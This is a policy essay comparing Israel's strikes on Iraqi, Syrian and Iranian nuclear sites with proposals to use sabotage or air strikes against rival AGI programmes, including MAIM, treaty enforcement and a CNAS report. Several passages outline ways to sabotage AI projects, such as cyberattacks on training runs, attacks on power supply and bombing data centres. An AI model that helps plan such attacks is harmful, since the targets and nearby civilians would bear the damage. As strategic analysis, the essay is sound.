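Experts disagreed from the start about whether attacking Iran would keep it from getting a bomb. After the first Israeli attacks, the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argued that Israel had set back Iran's progress toward a bomb only slightly, and probably only for a time, and had made an Iranian bomb more likely in the long run. It was published before the United States bombed Fordow, so it understates the damage to Iran's nuclear plants. But its judgement also rests on Iran's intentions, since an attack may make the country's leaders want a bomb more.

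Braut-Hegghammer had made a similar prediction in 2011. She thought an attack could speed up the development of a bomb in a country that can already make its own bomb material but whose leaders have not agreed to build a weapon, and she named Iran as the example.

By contrast, *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, considers Iran unlikely to restart its programme successfully, "like Iraq and Syria before it". Iraq is a poor precedent, because it restarted after 1981 with a bigger programme. Syria relied on North Korea, while Iran has its own engineers and probably still has at least some of its uranium.

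Doreen Horschig, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, looked at the strikes' effect beyond Iran and argues that they did not set back nonproliferation diplomacy and may even have helped it. This could be true of other countries, which have seen what happened to a state that came close to a nuclear weapon. In Iran's case the evidence points the other way, since inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites in November 2026.

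The strikes on Iran clearly removed its known capacity to enrich uranium in large amounts. It is much less clear that they lengthened the time Iran would need to build a first bomb. That depends on the missing uranium stock and perhaps on the unlocated plant at Isfahan. Without either, Iran would need years to rebuild, but with both it might need only a political decision, some further enrichment and the work of making a weapon. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence which is closer to the truth, and that uncertainty alone makes the result worse than Israel's at al-Kibar.

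### Why Washington joined in

The United States condemned Israel's attack in 1981 and tolerated the one in 2007. In 2025 it joined an Israeli campaign against Iran after nine days, and in 2026 the two countries attacked Iran together. For decades Israel had faced only a small penalty from its ally for such attacks, and against Iran it received military support instead.

Governments had sought partners for such attacks before. Fuhrmann reports that Israel approached Iran in 1977 about jointly striking Iraq's nuclear sites, and that Indian leaders wanted Israel's help against Kahuta. After the Osirak raid, Libya sought Iraqi and Soviet help to hit Dimona. None of these proposals led to a joint attack, nor did the Soviet approach over South Africa or Olmert's request to Bush.

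Iran was different partly because Israel could not destroy Fordow alone. Israel destroyed al-Kibar after Bush declined to, but if Trump had declined in 2025, Fordow would have survived, and Iran would have had a working plant and a new reason to use it. The BESA Center argues that the Israeli campaign also opened Iranian airspace to American bombers, which made an American attack less dangerous than if the United States had gone first.

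CSIS emphasises that US officials thought time was on Iran's side and feared they would soon lose the chance to keep it from getting a bomb. Diplomacy over enrichment had stalled for more than a year, Iran had dismissed an American proposal that spring, and Trump had reportedly set a 60-day ultimatum in March. Khamenei had probably not decided to build a bomb, but CSIS thought the Israeli strikes had increased the pressure on him to do so. If that is right, Israel's attack gave the United States a stronger reason to attack.

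In the small model, a partner of this kind changes the chance of success as well as the penalty. Suppose Israel alone had a 0.6 chance of success and American bombers raised it to 0.9. If holding the prize forever is worth 10, the help would be worth 3 to Israel, as much as removing a penalty of 3. An ally that supplies the decisive weapon can also prevent an attack by withholding it, which gives the ally far more influence than Reagan had when he held back four jets after the Osirak strike.

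## Whether AI leaders could enforce a monopoly by force

Some writers on AI have proposed sabotage or air strikes to stop a country from building AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) or far exceeds them at nearly all (superintelligence). They fear that the first country to have such a system could dominate the rest, or that nobody could control the system. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria can be compared to such strikes because Israel kept a regional monopoly on nuclear weapons partly by bombing reactors, with no agreement entitling it to do so.

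### Three proposals for using force

People often run together three proposals that differ in who would attack and on what authority.

| Proposal | Who would attack whom | Authority | Nearest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a monopoly | A leading country attacks those catching up | Its own judgement | Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007 |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) | Rivals sabotage a country that is pulling ahead | Their own judgement | Egypt's plan to destroy Dimona in 1967 |
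| Treaty enforcement | Members attack a country that builds forbidden AI | An international agreement | The disarmament of Iraq after 1991 |

The best-known call for treaty enforcement came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Time magazine in March 2023, he urged governments to halt large AI training runs worldwide and to be willing to destroy a "rogue" data centre by air strike. Later draft treaties, including one by MIRI researchers, would forbid superintelligence until developers can build it safely and have members check one another's compliance. An attack under such a treaty would enforce a ban that also binds the attackers, so it would not give anyone a monopoly.

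Osirak is a poor precedent for enforcing an AI monopoly by force, because no treaty authorised the raid and the Security Council condemned it. Israel also did not claim to be enforcing Syria's safeguards agreement when it bombed al-Kibar. The disarmament of Iraq after the Gulf War is a closer precedent, because a Security Council resolution gave the inspectors their powers.

A treaty on AI would also be hard to enforce against countries that refused to sign it. Its members could consent to the use of force against themselves, but not on behalf of an outsider. To attack an outsider lawfully, they would need a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's permission. The United States, China and Russia can each veto that permission, so the treaty would be hardest to enforce against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

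### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

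According to Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a country to use an early lead in superintelligence to build still more powerful AI, improve its cyber defences and attacks, and speed up military research, until even a nuclear-armed rival could not put up much resistance. A rival that saw this coming might prefer to risk a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that the rival would also be in danger if the developers lost control of the system.

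The commitment problem arises here too. The leading country could promise not to use its superintelligence against anyone, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack the power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. They think AI powers are already vulnerable to each other in this way. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

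"Superintelligence Strategy" also advises the United States against a crash project to win a monopoly on superintelligence, because China would respond and the huge complex required would be easy to find and attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is almost the reverse of the Begin doctrine. Israel already had nuclear weapons and attacked countries that did not, whereas under MAIM it is the leading country that has to fear an attack.

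One weakness in comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence is that a rival has to act before the dangerous project succeeds. It must find the project, recognise how far it has got and disable it in time. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, and needs only a few surviving weapons to do terrible damage. The rival's task is much more like Israel's at al-Kibar in 2007 than like deterring the Soviet Union.

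### What the critics doubt

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, raised objections of this kind within weeks in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025), and one of them restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threat is also unlikely to slow anyone down, because a country that thinks it can finish before its rival attacks has a reason to hurry.

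In their joint critique of mutual sabotage, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM would bring stability. Delaney's separate article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and weighs each. This is useful because doubts about each claim compound. If an argument needed three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of being right, it would have only about a 34% chance of being right.

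MIRI's researchers are more sympathetic to deterrence, but want governments to draw a clearer line and to draw it earlier. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a government that waited for proof of a bid for dominance might act too late. Israel also risked acting too late, after reactor fuel was first loaded, but it could at least estimate when that would happen.

Superintelligence also may not let a country dominate its rivals. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other despite AGI. An attacker could not test in realistic conditions whether its AI would find and destroy every enemy missile. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver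 weapons in other ways. A country with AGI might become much richer and stronger than its rival and still not dare to invade it.

If Fearon is right, a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal has little reason to start a war over AGI. But it might start one anyway if its leaders believe otherwise. Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what it can do. Begin's cabinet, for example, saw Osirak as a greater threat than many of its experts did.

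Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to the critics by comparing MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is a good answer to the objection about thresholds, because governments do sometimes attack on evidence well short of proof. The United States bombed Iran in June 2025 though Iran had crossed no agreed line, and only three months after American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

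In other ways the Iranian case does not support MAIM. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States, so the attack looked more like a leader enforcing a monopoly than a rival sabotaging a leader. Years of threats and sabotage had also failed to deter Iran from enriching uranium. The bombing then left outsiders unable to say where the uranium was. If an attack left rivals similarly unable to track a country's AI programme, they would have even less of the information that MAIM requires.

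### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers the position of a country that fears a preventive attack on its AI programme. The attacker might target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the people who work on them. It could use missiles, malware, sabotage or assassination. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear programmes. Mueller sorts the possible defences into three groups.

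Mueller calls the first approach "protect and preempt". A country can shoot down incoming weapons, hide its facilities, harden them or spread the work over enough places that no single loss matters. Most of the burden comes before any attack, partly as slower AI progress, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Iraq took this approach after 1981, hiding its enrichment plants and building a copy of the main one. A country could also attack its rival's weapons before the rival uses them, but Mueller warns that this could set off a major war.

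The second approach, "threaten and respond", relies on punishment. Nuclear and conventional forces probably do much to deter a large attack on American or Chinese data centres, but a threat to use them in response to a small act of sabotage is hard to believe. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry might not be enough either. A country that is losing the race might gladly give up its programme to stop the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess. Covert attacks are harder to deter because the victim cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify, though such attacks may also do less damage.

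Under "reassure and reward", a country tries to make peace more attractive to its rival. It could share technology, open its programme to outside scrutiny or even leave its data centres exposed on purpose, as the MAIM proposal suggests. But it could later take back whatever it had offered, so Mueller favours rewards that continue only as long as both sides behave. He also doubts that Washington could easily keep America's AI industry vulnerable as a gesture of good faith, because the industry is large, has spare capacity in many places and belongs mostly to private companies.

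Some of these measures conflict. A country cannot both protect its data centres and keep them exposed, and sharing technology can help a rival prepare an attack. Mueller prefers steps with few such side effects, especially resilience and the ability to trace covert attacks. He also thinks the leading country should avoid overselling AGI's military potential. The US government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by saying how powerful their systems will become.

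Frelinger and Mueller (2026) expand the preference for resilience into a full strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whichever country is ahead. Their strategy would not require a preventive strike because it does not depend on winning or slowing the AI race.

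### Would a leader strike to keep its lead?

Most of the debate about MAIM concerns a country that is falling behind. In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also consider a leader that attacks to protect its position. They use three scenarios to examine how pressure for preventive war might build. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

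This finding suggests that the most likely kind of AI war is the one that most resembles Israel's Begin doctrine. One plausible reason is that a country without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent over a danger that might never arrive. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect it to make an attack cheaper and more effective.

The paper later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, discusses that version in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The paper's framework has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth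 and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. If they convince politicians that AGI will transform the world, they may make an attack more likely, but keeping politicians uninformed is not an attractive policy either.

In the summer of 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a prominent Washington think tank, joined this discussion with *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. The paper's summary does not mention bombing, but it recommends that Washington hold an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first, and setting up diplomatic channels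 on AI with allies and with China.

Press accounts focused on the most extreme option. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages from the report in which the United States is the "laggard state" and China has AGI. The laggard could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes as calling this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

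Stokes wants the government to study an attack, but he does not advise one. His scenarios also cover two of the three proposals. The United States would be protecting a lead, as Israel did, if it bombed Chinese data centres while it was ahead, but it would be a follower sabotaging the leader if it bombed them after China had built AGI.

### How well the comparison with Osirak and al-Kibar holds

Israel's raids depended on conditions that an AI leader might not have. The table compares those conditions with the ones an AI leader would face in attacking China or a weaker country without nuclear weapons.

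| Condition | Iraq and Syria | China | A weaker country |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible target | One reactor in each country | Many data centres, and models that anyone can copy | Perhaps a few large sites |
| Detection in time | Early for Osirak, a few months before completion for al-Kibar | Doubtful, with no clear threshold | Easier if it imports its chips |
| Slow rebuilding | Syria never rebuilt, Iraq switched to another method | Uncertain | Slow if suppliers cut it off |
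| No grave retaliation | None followed either raid | Possible nuclear war | Less severe, but not negligible |
| Tolerant allies | Yes | Unlikely | Depends on the country |

Large data centres are easy enough to see and, as Stokes says, ordinary bombs can destroy them. But Israel had to destroy only one building in each strike, while an attacker trying to enforce an AI monopoly might have to destroy dozens of data centres. *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a future in which much of an economy depends on "a few dozen" very large campuses. If China relied on 30 of them and each attack had a 90% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 4% chance of destroying all 30, and on average three would survive.

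An attacker could do serious harm without hitting every campus, because advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power both to train and to run. But bombs would not reliably destroy a trained model. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and its owner can keep copies of the file that holds them in other cities or countries. Copying the file is easy and leaves the original in place, unlike removing plutonium from a reactor, which takes shielded flasks and leaves less of it behind.

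Chinese developers have made this harder still for an attacker by publishing the weights of many of their models, including the best open ones in the world. CNAS (2026) lists the regulation of increasingly capable Chinese open-source models among the questions facing American policymakers. Once a model's weights are published, bombing the computers that trained it cannot take them back. An attack meant to stop a particular system would therefore have to come before training ended, much as Israel wanted to strike before the fuel went in. A later attack could only limit how many copies China could run.

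The attacker would need good information to meet such a deadline. Al-Kibar was hard to find, but once Israel had identified it as a reactor, its likely purpose was fairly clear. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a model for medicine, business or war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and inspections thorough enough to distinguish them would expose industrial and military secrets.

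Vaynman and Volpe expect outsiders to notice most breakthroughs, since private companies lead the field and want to advertise what they can do. A rival would then know how capable a system was but not what a government meant to do with it, which was also the difficulty with Osirak. CNAS warns that AGI might not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. It therefore recommends that Washington track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems.

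Time would also be short. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads China in advanced models by a matter of months. Israel needed about six months to go from the photographs of al-Kibar to the raid, with only one building to study and one ally to consult. An American president who decided to protect a new AGI monopoly might have about the same time to find the Chinese projects, judge how advanced they were and prepare for a possible war. If the lead were shorter than estimated, the monopoly might end before a strike could begin.

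An AI leader also risks attacking a programme that does not exist. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community does not pursue it as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley does and might never do so. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack could quickly change China's plans, as the raid on Osirak changed Saddam Hussein's.

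### How long a strike would set China back

The delay from bombing a data centre depends mostly on how quickly the chips can be replaced. Companies can put up the buildings fast. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, whereas al-Kibar took about six years to build. But xAI could buy its chips from Nvidia. China has been under American export controls and might need much longer to replace lost chips. Chips could then be the one thing China could not easily obtain again, as North Korean expertise was for Syria.

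China could also adapt, as Iraq did when it turned from plutonium to enriched uranium. Chinese developers might spread training over many small sites, rent computers abroad or find methods that need less computing power. China has far more engineers and factories than Iraq had, and it makes its own AI chips, though not the best ones.

A short delay might still be worth more in AI than it was in the nuclear cases. If an AGI could speed up its own improvement, a country that gained an extra year might turn a narrow lead into a very large one. Israel could not use the years after 1981 this way, since delaying Iraq did not make Israel's own weapons more powerful. People who expect such rapid improvement therefore have a stronger argument for attacking than the historical record alone suggests. The argument fails if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. Mueller assumes that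 this spread would take more than a few years, and CNAS writes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance".

### Retaliation and allies

The comparison with Israel is weakest on retaliation. Iraq was in no position to retaliate in 1981, and Syria chose not to in 2007. China has nuclear weapons that can reach the United States, and it could not ignore the bombing of large data centres on its own territory, even if the attacker made no public statement. Fear of the military consequences helped dissuade President Kennedy's officials from attacking Chinese nuclear plants even before China had a bomb.

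Cyberattacks might be safer because, according to Wilkins, Stokes thinks they might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Malware that quietly damaged a training run would let Beijing avoid a public response, as Israel's silence about the al-Kibar strike did for Assad. But sabotage has seldom ended a programme, and the 1979 explosion that damaged Osirak's core only delayed the reactor. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, so a saboteur would probably have to succeed many times without anyone finding out how.

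Allies would also have more to lose than they did in Israel's case. The United States and Europe tolerated the raids on Iraq and Syria partly because the fighting ended within hours and did not reach them. A war with China could lead to missile strikes on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Allied governments might refuse to let American aircraft use their bases. That would make an attack much harder, whereas Reagan's delay in delivering a few fighter jets did not limit what Israel could do.

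### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, during the war that the United States and Israel had started on 28 February. Iran was already fighting the United States, and it hit valuable American-owned property within its reach. Nothing suggests that it was trying to stop anyone from developing AGI, so these were not preventive strikes like Israel's on Osirak and al-Kibar.

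Mueller had pointed out in 2025 that AI facilities might come under attack in wars unrelated to AI. For example, he wrote, either side in a war over Taiwan might threaten the other's data centres to force concessions or weaken its economy. The attacks in the Gulf resembled this scenario more than the Osirak strike.

They do show that a country far behind in AI can damage expensive computing facilities if it has missiles or drones and a target nearby. Data centres in the United States and China are safer. Modern War Institute notes that most are inside their own country's borders, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Companies that build in the Gulf for its cheap energy give up some of this protection. The danger has not driven all investors away, and Saudi Arabia and Oman have committed to projects of several gigawatts.

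### Weaker countries

Israel's method might work better against a country that has only a few large data centres, imports its chips and has no nuclear weapons. The attacker would have fewer buildings to find. Chip shipments would give some warning, much as Iraq's purchases from France and Italy did, and the country might be unable to replace destroyed chips if its suppliers stopped selling. A strike would probably kill far fewer people than a war with China, and lose the attacker far less allied support.

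An AI leader that supplies the chips has a better option than bombing. It can refuse to sell them or limit how many it sells, as France could have limited the fuel for Osirak. Such restrictions are lawful and easy to reverse. The leader would be tempted to use force mainly if another supplier, most likely China, stepped in. It would then be attacking a project in which its main rival had an interest, and the target would be less isolated.

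A weaker country can also retaliate against the leader's property abroad. Iraq could do little to Israel in 1981, but Iran struck Amazon's data centres in two countries within weeks of being attacked in 2026. A leader that puts some of its computing power in exposed places gives weaker enemies targets. In the Gulf, the data centres a leader wanted to destroy might even belong to its own companies.

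The larger difficulty is that stopping weaker countries would not give the United States a monopoly. Iraq and Syria were among the few states in Israel's region that tried to build a bomb, so two raids did much to keep Israel the only nuclear power there. In AI, the United States' closest rival is China, which has nuclear weapons. Even if the United States bombed every ambitious AI programme in countries without nuclear weapons, China would still be only months behind.
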